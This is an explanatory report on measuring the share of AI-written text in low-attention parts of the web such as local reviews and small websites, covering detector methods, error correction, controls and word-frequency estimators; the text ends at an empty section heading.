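# Measuring how much machine-generated text fills low-attention corners of the web

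## What counts as machine-generated text, and what is being counted

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. They became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people now draft web pages, product reviews, news items and answers to customers with them. Nobody keeps a register of which published texts came from a model, so people can only estimate how much of the web is machine-written. This is especially hard in places where people read casually and seldom check: reviews of local tradesmen, small-town news sites, customer support chats, and the many small websites that few others link to.

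Take a review of a plumber, thirty words long and invented for the purpose:

> Called on a Sunday about a leaking boiler. Dave came within two hours, explained the problem clearly, fixed it and left the place tidy. Fair price. Would definitely use again.

A customer could have written a short, friendly review of a plumber, or a chatbot could have produced it from the prompt "write a friendly review of a plumber". The customer could also have given the chatbot the facts and posted the result. It is unclear how anyone could find out which of these happened.

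A text's words alone cannot settle whether a person or a model wrote it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a mathematical essay on AI-text detection, describes two lotteries, one drawing from everything people might write and the other from everything models might write. Any text that could come from both leaves some doubt about its source. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate any method can reach is half the overlap between the two distributions, so with a 40% overlap the best possible detector would still get one text in five wrong. More text can help, though Schnell points out that the mathematics alone does not guarantee it. Thirty words of stock praise give a detector very little evidence, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Open Pangram, a widely used free detector, needs at least 50 words.

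Other evidence lies outside the text. The review site can see the account's history, and the plumber may have a job sheet for that Sunday. Someone could also ring the reviewer, ask what was wrong with the boiler, and follow up on the answer, as the interrogator does in Alan Turing's imitation game. A detector that reads only the finished text can't do this. Schnell calls this kind of work authentication, meaning finding evidence that ties a particular text to a particular person, though hardly anyone would bother to do it for a plumber's review. Schnell separates it from attribution, which means working out only what sort of source best explains the words.

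### What makes a corner of the web low-attention

"Low-attention" mostly means that few people bother to check what is published. Each item has few readers, so an empty or false one can stay up for years before anyone complains. Items are published with little or no editing, and the people best placed to check them have little to gain from doing so.

While the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was preparing a ban on fake reviews, a member of the public told it that large online retailers get little benefit from making sure reviews are accurate. That is one person's opinion, but the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) does little to change the incentive, because its ban on fake reviews does not cover sites that merely host what consumers submit. British law is stricter and requires traders who publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate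 steps to prevent and remove fakes, according to *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

For ordinary websites, links give a rough measure of attention. Visokay and colleagues rank domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to them. The domains near the bottom include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Links only approximate readership, because a page that nobody links to may still turn up in a search and matter a good deal to someone choosing a roofer.

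### Who wrote it, and whether it is sincere

As the plumber's case shows, whether a model wrote a suspicious review doesn't determine whether the review reports something that happened. People often confuse the two questions.

| | The experience was real | The experience was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the words** | The customer types the review on her phone after the repair | The plumber pays someone to write fifty reviews under different names |
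| **A model wrote the words** | The customer gives a chatbot the facts and posts its version | The plumber buys a batch of bot-written reviews from a broker |

The CMA and the FTC both judge whether a review is fake by whether it reports the writer's real experience, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. For the CMA, a review is fake if it "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The FTC asks whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or service, and whether the review misrepresents what happened. A paid review is not necessarily fake. The FTC puts no liability on individual consumers who write honest reviews for money, and the CMA treats hidden payment as a separate offence.

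The example of fifty reviews under different names comes from the FTC, and the bot-written batch is close to one of the CMA's examples. People forget the sincere review written in a model's words. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) treats it as one of the main ways AI text enters review sites, as individuals use AI tools to write or improve what they post.

In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering any tool for generating reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it lifted the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the original complaint had acknowledged an honest use, which was to generate a first draft for the customer to edit. The complaint also described users who each generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, probably more than one person could write from experience, but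 it never alleged that anyone had published them.

A perfect detector of machine-generated text would be a poor detector of fake reviews. It would flag a real customer who used a chatbot and miss someone paid to write fifty reviews by hand. But using a chatbot can also make a sincere review inaccurate. A customer might tell the chatbot only that a plumber was quick, and the chatbot might add that he left the place tidy, because reviews of plumbers tend to mention it. If he left a puddle, the customer has unintentionally posted something false.

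### How much machine writing makes a text AI text

AI-generated text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and a model then edited, expanded or translated. "AI text" covers both. *Project Rachel* (2025), a paper on whether an AI can become a scholarly author, makes a similar distinction. It defines assistance as work in which the person keeps intellectual ownership of the ideas and prose throughout, and generation as work in which the human part is minimal.

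Writers use AI to varying degrees. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) distinguishes six levels, from text with no AI in it, through autocomplete, to text that comes from a short prompt, a detailed prompt, a long conversation or an automated pipeline. On a strict reading, phone autocomplete would make many reviews of plumbers "AI-assisted", but few people would want to count them as machine-generated. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes. In the heavier of its AI-assisted classes, the model takes over the higher-level organisation of the language, and in the fully generated class it starts from only a topic or a writing direction.

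A single scale also mixes up the source of a text's content with the source of its wording, which *D2C-Routing* (2026), a paper on detecting mixed authorship, keeps separate. Every fact in the customer's review came from her, but the review is AI-generated by the definition above because a chatbot wrote the sentences. If someone instead asks a chatbot for an opinion and retells it in his own words, a method that works on wording will probably count his text as human, even though the content came from a machine.

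Other definitions would give different results. Schnell lists several that people might reasonably hold: text is machine-generated if any machine-written words survive in the final version, if a model wrote most of the words, if a model wrote the first draft, or if the main argument came from a model. Anyone who builds a detector picks one of these, knowingly or not, when deciding which training examples to label "AI".

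A detector's threshold can also determine what counts as machine-generated text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for web pages that a model had written or substantially edited. Their detector scores each page from 0, for fully human text, to 1, for fully AI-generated text. They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, a cut-off they chose to agree with a commercial detector from the same company as theirs. The total can therefore include pages that a person wrote and a model reworked. Visokay and colleagues also count AI-generated and AI-edited text together. Either approach would give a higher share than counting only AI-generated text on the same pages.

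### Unit, denominator and weight

Even if everyone agreed on what AI text is, its measured share would depend on whether researchers count words, documents or whole sites. A local news site with one machine-written article among a thousand is almost free of AI text if they count words or documents, but it can be an "AI site" if they count sites. Studies of the web mostly count pages. This works well enough for a roofer's home page, but a page of reviews gets a single score that doesn't describe any individual review. Visokay and colleagues also exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, about 80 English words, so they would not count a shorter review on a page of its own.

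The denominator matters at least as much. The share of all pages online at a given moment includes pages from years when hardly anyone could have used a model, so it will usually be far lower than the share of new pages, which measures what people are publishing now. Bestvater and colleagues report both. The share of new pages is harder to get right because many pages carry no date. In the samples the Pew Research Center drew from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected about once a month, only about 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

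A survey can count every page equally, so that a rabbit breeder's page counts as much as a page on Wikimedia, or it can weight pages by how often people see them. Outsiders rarely know how often that is, so Visokay and colleagues use PageRank as a proxy. It approximates the share of time that a surfer who clicked on links at random would spend on each domain. Across their crawls, the least-linked tier holds 38% of the pages with enough text to test but 21% of the exposure estimated by PageRank. The most-linked tier, which contains only about 900 domains, holds 4% of those pages and 30% of the exposure. If AI text is concentrated in the least-linked tier, counting pages equally will make it look more common than weighting them by PageRank would.

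A hypothetical set of 1,000 pages shows how much these choices can change a headline figure. Of these pages, 200 were published after ChatGPT's release, and 70 of those contain AI text. The other 800 are older, but their owners have since run 30 of them through a model. Of the 100 pages with AI text, 50 are AI-generated and 50 are AI-assisted. Every page is 500 words long. A model wrote all the words on the AI-generated pages and a fifth of the words on the AI-assisted ones. The set gets 100,000 visits a month, 5,000 of them to pages with AI text.

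| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated pages, among all pages | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Pages with any AI text, among all pages | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Pages with any AI text, among newer pages | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| Visits to pages with any AI text | 5,000 of 100,000 visits | 5% |
| Words that a model wrote | 30,000 of 500,000 words | 6% |

All the figures in this example are correct. "One page in twenty" and "more than a third of new pages" both describe the same set of pages. The two figures of 5% match only by coincidence, since one excludes assisted text and the other includes it, but counts visits instead of pages.

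### Errors, and four ways of estimating

In the invented set, unlike in real ones, we know whether each page is AI text. The true share of AI text is the prevalence. A detector gives a flag rate, which is the share of documents it labels as AI text. The gap between the flag rate and the prevalence depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI text it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of human text it wrongly flags.

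Suppose a researcher runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on the 1,000 pages. It flags 90 of the 100 pages with AI text and 45 of the 900 without. The flag rate is therefore 13.5%, although the prevalence is 10%, and a third of the flagged pages were written without AI. On 1,000 pages from 2019, the same detector would raise about 50 flags, nearly all of them errors. Old text like this, called a pre-ChatGPT control, is therefore good for measuring the false-positive rate, and a short formula can then convert a flag rate into an estimate of prevalence. Schnell stresses that both rates depend on the detector and the kind of writing it is used on, so figures from student essays may not hold for dog walkers' websites.

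Researchers have four families of method for estimating how much AI text there is:

- Detectors judge documents one at a time, and the researcher counts the flags and corrects for the errors.
- Word-frequency statistics estimate the share for a whole collection from how often it uses words that models favour, such as "delve", without a verdict on any single document.
- Records of platform filters show how many reviews a site's own software and staff hid or removed, often on the strength of account data that outsiders never see.
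- Incentive-based identification infers hidden manipulation from differences between places where it pays and places where it does not.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, use an incentive-based approach because AI text in reviews can rarely be observed directly. They compare verified reviews, which the review site Trustpilot has tied to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones, just before and just after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices.

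Detectors and word frequencies provide evidence of whether AI wrote a text, so a sincere customer who writes with a chatbot adds as much to their totals as a fraudster who does the same. Platform filters and incentive comparisons are used to find manipulation, so using them to count AI text requires a further assumption about whether the manipulators wrote with AI.

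## Detecting single documents and correcting for detector errors

There are two main kinds of detector. Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a text is to an existing language model, so they need no examples of AI text to learn from. Trained classifiers learn the difference from large collections of texts labelled "human" or "AI".

### How Binoculars scores a text

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, built a zero-shot detector that other researchers have since used to survey the web. It exploits the way language models process text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had a high probability, it is unsurprising. The log-perplexity of a text is its average surprise per token:

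> log-perplexity = −(1/L) × the sum, over all L tokens, of log p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Models mostly pick likely tokens, while people pick unlikely ones more often, so machine-generated text tends to have lower perplexity than human text.

Perplexity alone is a poor detector because it also depends on the subject of the text. Hans and colleagues give the example of a passage GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about an astrophysicist capybara. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the averages for both human and machine text. The request explains the odd combination of words, but a detector doesn't have access to it.

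Binoculars therefore uses a second model to estimate how much surprise to expect at each point. Cross-perplexity is the first model's average surprise at the second model's predictions, rather than at the real text:

> log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × the sum, over all L positions and all possible tokens v, of q(v) × log p(v)

> Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

In the first of these formulas, p(v) is the first model's probability for a token and q(v) is the second model's.

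Suppose a review begins "He left the place" and only three words could follow. The first model gives "tidy" a probability of 0.6, "clean" 0.3 and "sticky" 0.1. The second model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the expected surprise is 0.97. If the next word is "tidy", the actual surprise is 0.51 and the ratio is 0.53, which points towards a machine. If it is "sticky", the surprise is 2.30 and the ratio is 2.38, which points towards a person. A real score averages both quantities over the whole text before dividing, so it doesn't depend on a single word.

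An odd subject raises both the expected and the actual surprise, so their ratio cancels much of the effect. The capybara passage scored 0.73. Human text averages about 1, and Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as machine-written. In the original tests, it caught over 90% of texts from ChatGPT and other models of the time while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. Its two models are Falcon-7B and a version of Falcon-7B tuned to follow instructions. Both are small open models from 2023, which matters a great deal for newer text.

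### How trained classifiers learn

Pangram is the commercial classifier that most of the recent studies use. Emi and Spero (2024) explain in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* how they trained an early version. For each human text in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" with closely matching content. Because the two texts are so similar in content, the classifier has to learn from how they are written. Most pairs were too easy for the classifier to learn much from, so they ran the initial classifier over a large pool of human text and collected the texts it wrongly flagged. They then had models write mirrors of those texts and retrained the classifier on the harder set.

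A classifier with only two labels doesn't fit well when a person wrote a text and a model edited it. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate how much editing a text has had. They started with human texts from before the release of large language models in 2022, including Amazon and Google reviews, and had models edit them using 303 different instructions, from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One measure counts the phrases in the edited version that are close in meaning to phrases in the original. The classifier learns to predict the size of this difference using only the edited version, because in practice nobody has the original.

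Pangram's version 3 series uses the EditLens method. Open Pangram, a free detector that anyone can download, is a small EditLens model. The Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues used it for their estimates.

A newer option is to ask a general-purpose chatbot model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and a fixed prompt asking who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Across 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. Chatbot models have only recently become this accurate. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time in 2024, against 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. One co-author works at Pangram Labs, though the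 results do little to promote the company's product, which cost $376 per 1,000 documents against $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What independent tests have found

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran one of the few independent tests to include reviews. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews, 100 restaurant reviews, blogs, news, résumés and extracts from novels. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers tested three commercial detectors and an older open classifier based on RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2 output.

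| Detector | Human Amazon reviews flagged | Human restaurant reviews flagged | AI reviews missed, by model and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0% to 2% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% to 7% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 52% | 17% to 51% |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts they then scored. For restaurant reviews, Pangram's best threshold was 0.0021, whereas an ordinary user might choose 0.5. AI restaurant reviews scored on average only 0.80 to 0.89 higher than human ones, depending on the model. Thai and colleagues found that Pangram at the time gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, so this gap suggests that a threshold of 0.5 would have missed roughly a tenth to a fifth of AI restaurant reviews.

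Two small tests from 2026 found even fewer errors. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing and on AI text generated from prompts of a few words. According to The Decoder, a news site, the human sample held 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. None of the three missed more than 0.7% of the AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither detector made a mistake. But finding no false positives in 495 human texts is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, and finding none in 200 with a rate of up to about 1.5%. That uncertainty may be acceptable to a teacher judging a single text, but it is serious for someone measuring a corner of the web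 where 1% of the text is AI.

Detectors do much worse on writing unlike what they usually handle. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed paragraphs from scientific papers, had models fill the gaps in the style of the original, and set most of the detectors to flag 0.1% of human passages. On ordinary prose paragraphs that leading models wrote in the papers' source files, Binoculars caught 0.2%, an EditLens model caught 34%, and Pangram 4, using its own labels, caught 80%. In the company's *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report that Pangram 4 misses about 0.3% of AI texts. The two Pangram results don't conflict, since they come from different texts, but they show that an accuracy figure means little without a description of the test set.

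### From flag rate to prevalence

Even a detector that often makes mistakes can give a good estimate for a whole collection, provided the researcher knows how often it makes them. If a share p of the documents is AI text, the detector correctly flags part of that share and wrongly flags part of the remaining 1 − p. Therefore:

> flag rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the prevalence:

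> prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 10% of a collection, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the prevalence of AI documents is (10 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 11.4%. In a collection of 1,000 documents, that is about 114 AI documents, of which the detector catches about 91. It also wrongly flags about 9 of the 886 human documents, which brings the total to 100 flags. The prevalence is higher than the flag rate here because the detector misses about 23 AI documents and wrongly flags only 9 human ones.

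Only about one flag in eleven is wrong in this collection. The same detector does much worse when AI text is rare. On 10,000 documents it would give these results:

| True prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 93% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row, since nearly all the documents are human-written in each case, while the number of correct flags falls. At a prevalence of 1%, most of the flagged documents are human-written. The formula can still recover the 1% from the flag rate of 1.79%, but only if the researcher uses the right false-positive rate. If she assumes 1.5% when the true rate is 1%, the estimate falls to under 0.4%. If she assumes 2%, the estimate is negative.

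The estimate also becomes unstable when the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With a flag rate of 3%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of only 5%, the estimated prevalence is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 50%. If the true sensitivity is 4%, the estimate rises to 67%, and at 3% it reaches 100%. The division also magnifies sampling error. In a sample of 1,000 documents, a flag rate of 3% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Dividing by 0.04 turns that into more than 13 points of prevalence, whereas a detector with 80% sensitivity would leave it at about 0.7. When the two rates are equal, the detector flags human and AI text equally often, so the flag rate can't be used to estimate prevalence. Huang and colleagues found this on text extracted from PDFs, where Binoculars caught about 0.1% of prose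 by leading models, the same as the false-positive rate they had set.

Researchers were already correcting counts of fake reviews in this way a decade before ChatGPT. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, studied hotel reviews on six sites, including TripAdvisor, Yelp and Expedia. They trained a text classifier on reviews they assumed were truthful and fakes they had paid people to write, then corrected its count for its estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate. They also built a Bayesian version, which treats those two rates as uncertain instead of fixed. They concluded that deception was growing at different rates on different sites, and attributed the differences to how hard each site made it to post a review.

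Sensitivity was the weak point, because Ott, Cardie and Hancock could measure how well the classifier caught the fakes they had commissioned, but not the ones hotels were really posting. Researchers who test a detector on AI text they generated themselves face the same problem. Visokay and colleagues also use a Bayesian model, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the range around their final estimate.

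### Old text as a control

The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than the sensitivity because pages from before ChatGPT can serve as a control. They have an advantage over a general benchmark because they can come from the same archive as the new pages, in the same formats and on similar subjects.

Detectors differ widely in how often they flag pages that predate ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues took 20,100 pages from 30 monthly crawls that Common Crawl made before ChatGPT's release. Open Pangram, a free model, flagged 1,593 of them, or 8%. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593. If Open Pangram had been flagging early machine text, Pangram 4, the stronger detector, should have found some of it too, so the 8% is almost certainly error. Bestvater and colleagues got a lower figure for Open Pangram, about 1% on crawls from 2021 and 2022. They sampled only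 English pages, while Visokay and colleagues included other languages, which may explain some of the gap. Applying either study's error rate to the other's pages would give a badly wrong answer.

The false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". The rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold once they included low-confidence verdicts too. The researchers could not estimate how much AI text the detectors missed, because nobody knows which recent applicants used AI. There is no archive of real-world text known to be machine-generated that is comparable to the archive of human text.

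Old text is an imperfect stand-in for what people write now. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Much of that rise may be real AI use, but the older abstracts cannot rule out that some of it comes from changes in people's own writing style. Archives can also contain machine-generated text. Desai and colleagues excluded some web text supposedly from before 2022 because it had AI-written summaries attached or looked like machine-translated spam.

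A chatbot used as a detector could also pass the control just by noticing an old date. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the text's age in nearly a tenth of its explanations for fully human texts. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, the leading models changed at most four verdicts on each question, no more than when the researchers reran the prompt.

### Short, foreign and formulaic text

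Many texts in low-attention places are very short. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites a test in which the share of AI text that Binoculars missed rose from 4% at 256 tokens to 20% at 128 tokens (roughly 100 English words). The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's sample average only 80 words. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. It missed up to 6.7% of the AI versions, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. These percentages are rough because there were only about 160 such passages from each model.

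Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, offer a reason why length matters. They compressed texts with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text more. In longer pieces, model-written text became steadily more compressible after about 20 sentences, while human text levelled off. The difference was much weaker between short posts on Reddit and posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Some of the regularity that separates the two kinds of writing seems to build up with length, and a thirty-word review is too short for much of it to appear.

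In languages other than English, detectors err mostly by missing machine text. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars rarely flagged human text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian or Arabic, but it also missed much of the machine text. On a non-English benchmark, Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 36% for the free model Open Pangram and 71% for Pangram 4, so the low figure is largely due to Open Pangram and not the texts. A survey that used a sensitivity measured on English text to correct its results for non-English pages would underestimate the amount of AI text in them.

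Hans and colleagues mention an earlier test in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers as machine-generated. Binoculars judged 99.67% of essays in a similar set correctly, whether or not someone had fixed the grammar. Pangram (2026) still listed fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so the problem had not entirely gone away.

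Detectors can mislabel formulaic text as machine-written because it is predictable no matter who wrote it. Binoculars gives the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have seen it many times in training. When He and Govindan checked websites from 2014 that their system had wrongly labelled as machine-written, they found one that hosts the Bible and an HP shopping site full of standard disclaimers. Small business sites also have a lot of formulaic text, such as cookie notices, terms of service, and a paragraph about "quality workmanship" repeated on every page.

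The system from He and Govindan runs Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and judges the site by the spread of scores. It first drops pages with fewer than 200 tokens, pages that are mostly lists or fragments, and pages that largely repeat others on the same site. With these filters, the share of human sites wrongly flagged fell from 1.7% to 0.12%, and the share of machine-written sites missed fell from 13.7% to 1.5%. But the filters kept only about a fifth of 50 million recent pages, so the low error rates apply only to sites with plenty of continuous English prose.

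### Text with two authors

A model's light edits may leave a text almost unchanged, and detectors and benchmarks label the result differently. In one benchmark that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. The benchmark still labels these texts AI prose, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after the editing passes a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that comparison. The chatbot models also had more trouble with these texts. On their smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the prose of 96.5% of fully AI texts, but only 81% of texts in which a model had written up or reworked a person's ideas.

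Edited text is hard to detect partly because it has no single style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) contrasts the consistent style of models writing from scratch with the varied marks they leave when editing. Some words do indicate that a model edited the text. For example, "notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones. A model's draft edited by a person may be even harder to detect. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detection in Russian, editing by human experts weakens detection more than switching to a different model does.

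The disagreement over labels affects the correction formula. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that a model had only lightly refined, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These percentages are sensitivities in a study that counts AI-assisted text, but false-positive rates in one that counts only AI-generated text. As false-positive rates they are very high, and a control made of old human text would not reveal them.

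A single flag rate cannot separate AI-generated text from AI-assisted text. Suppose a detector flags 98% of AI-generated text, 40% of AI-assisted text and 1% of human-written text, and it flags 10% of a collection. The prevalence of AI text is 9.3% if all of it is AI-generated and 23.1% if all of it is AI-assisted. Any mixture gives a figure in between, and the researcher needs other evidence to choose one.

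### Ageing

He and Govindan ran the clearest test of what happens to a detector as language models change. In April 2025 they created 45 sites with Wix's AI website builder, and their Binoculars-based system missed about 2% of them. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, and the system missed all 67 sites they then made with it. The median page had a Binoculars score of 0.86 on the old sites, clearly on the machine side, and 0.97 on the new ones, close to the human average. When they replaced Binoculars with other open detectors, the best still missed 43%.

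Wix does not disclose which models it uses, so He and Govindan also had nine models released in 2026 replace the main text of human-written sites, with seven sites for each model. They retrained their system 30 times on different samples and reported the 90th percentile of the share missed, which is close to the worst result.

| Model that wrote the sites | Share of sites missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
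| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% to 29% |

Seven sites per model is a small sample, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The newest and most capable models produce text that is about as hard for Falcon-7B to predict as human writing.

With Pangram's commercial detector in place of Binoculars, the system identified all 67 new Wix sites. Pangram also correctly classified all of 660 Wix blog posts and 660 pages from 2014, while Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them even at its best threshold. That small experiment cost about $100. He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars. They therefore kept Binoculars for their survey of the web and treat its results as a lower bound.

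Trained classifiers also become less accurate as new models appear, sometimes abruptly. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on each company's earlier versions and tested them on the next one, allowing 1% false positives. For 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way, the classifier still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. It caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Those two versions' vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Classifiers trained on the newest OpenAI models also caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so updating a detector can make it worse at recognising older AI text that is still online.

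Retraining on all the versions did not fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 separate classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of the classifiers did, they caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

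Pangram's commercial detector also made far more errors on machine text than on human text. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled between 6.5% (for GPT-5) and 79.8% (for Muse-Glimmer) of the rewrites as fully human. It scored perfectly on the Wix posts, but the Wix builder wrote those from a short description, while the models in the abstract study rebuilt a human text from its key points. Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, after acknowledging that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September.

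Testing a detector on old human-written text can't show whether it has become worse at recognising new models, because it may still flag almost none of the human pages. Suppose the share of AI text in a collection doubles from 10% to 20% over two years, while a detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% and its false-positive rate stays at 1%. The flag rate goes from 9.9% to 9.8%. A researcher who kept using the original sensitivity would report almost no change in the share of AI text. To avoid this, she has to generate new test texts with the models in use at the time, and then guess how much of the collection came from each.

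People who want to avoid detection can also reduce a detector's sensitivity, for example by asking a model to imitate a particular writer. Testing the detector on text from ordinary prompts does not measure how often they succeed.

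## Estimating a share from word frequencies

Language models use certain words more often than people do, so those words become more common in a collection as models write more of it. The word "meticulous" in one review of a plumber is very weak evidence that a chatbot wrote the review. But if the word became ten times as common across a million reviews within two years, chatbots would be a likely cause, even though nobody could tell which reviews they wrote.

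### The mixture estimator

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, built an estimator on this idea to estimate how much of the peer review text at AI conferences came from ChatGPT. It needs two reference distributions. P describes how often words appear in human writing, and the researchers estimate it from texts older than ChatGPT. Q describes how often the same words appear in model-written text, which the researchers have to generate themselves. For peer reviews, they gave the model a paper and the instructions that human reviewers had received. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, instead had the model reduce human text to an outline and then write it out again in full.

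If models wrote a share α of the sentences in a collection, the whole collection follows a mixture of the two distributions:

> (1 − α)P + αQ

The estimator looks for the α that makes the observed sentences most probable, which means maximising this quantity:

> log-likelihood of α = the sum, over all sentences x, of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

A single word is enough to show how this works. Suppose people use "meticulous" in 1 of every 1,000 sentences, models use it in 20, and the collection has it in 4. A mixture would have it in (1 − α) × 1 + α × 20 of every 1,000 sentences, and the likelihood is highest when that equals the 4 observed. Therefore:

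> α = (4 − 1) / (20 − 1) = 3/19, or about 16%

This is the same formula that corrects a detector's flag rate, with the word used as a very poor detector that has a sensitivity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a collection of 100,000 sentences, "meticulous" would appear in about 400, of which models would have written about 316 and people about 84. Models would also have written about 15,500 sentences without it. The word is therefore not enough to identify who wrote a particular sentence, but the estimate for the whole collection would still have a standard error of only about one percentage point. With only 1,000 sentences, the standard error would be more than 10 points.

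The real estimator uses many words at once. Liang, Izzo and colleagues used every adjective except technical terms, because adjectives gave steadier results than other parts of speech. They calculated P(x) for a sentence by multiplying together the human frequency of each adjective that appears in it and one minus the human frequency of each adjective that doesn't, as if words occurred independently. They calculated Q(x) the same way from the model's frequencies.

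### Testing the estimator on known mixtures

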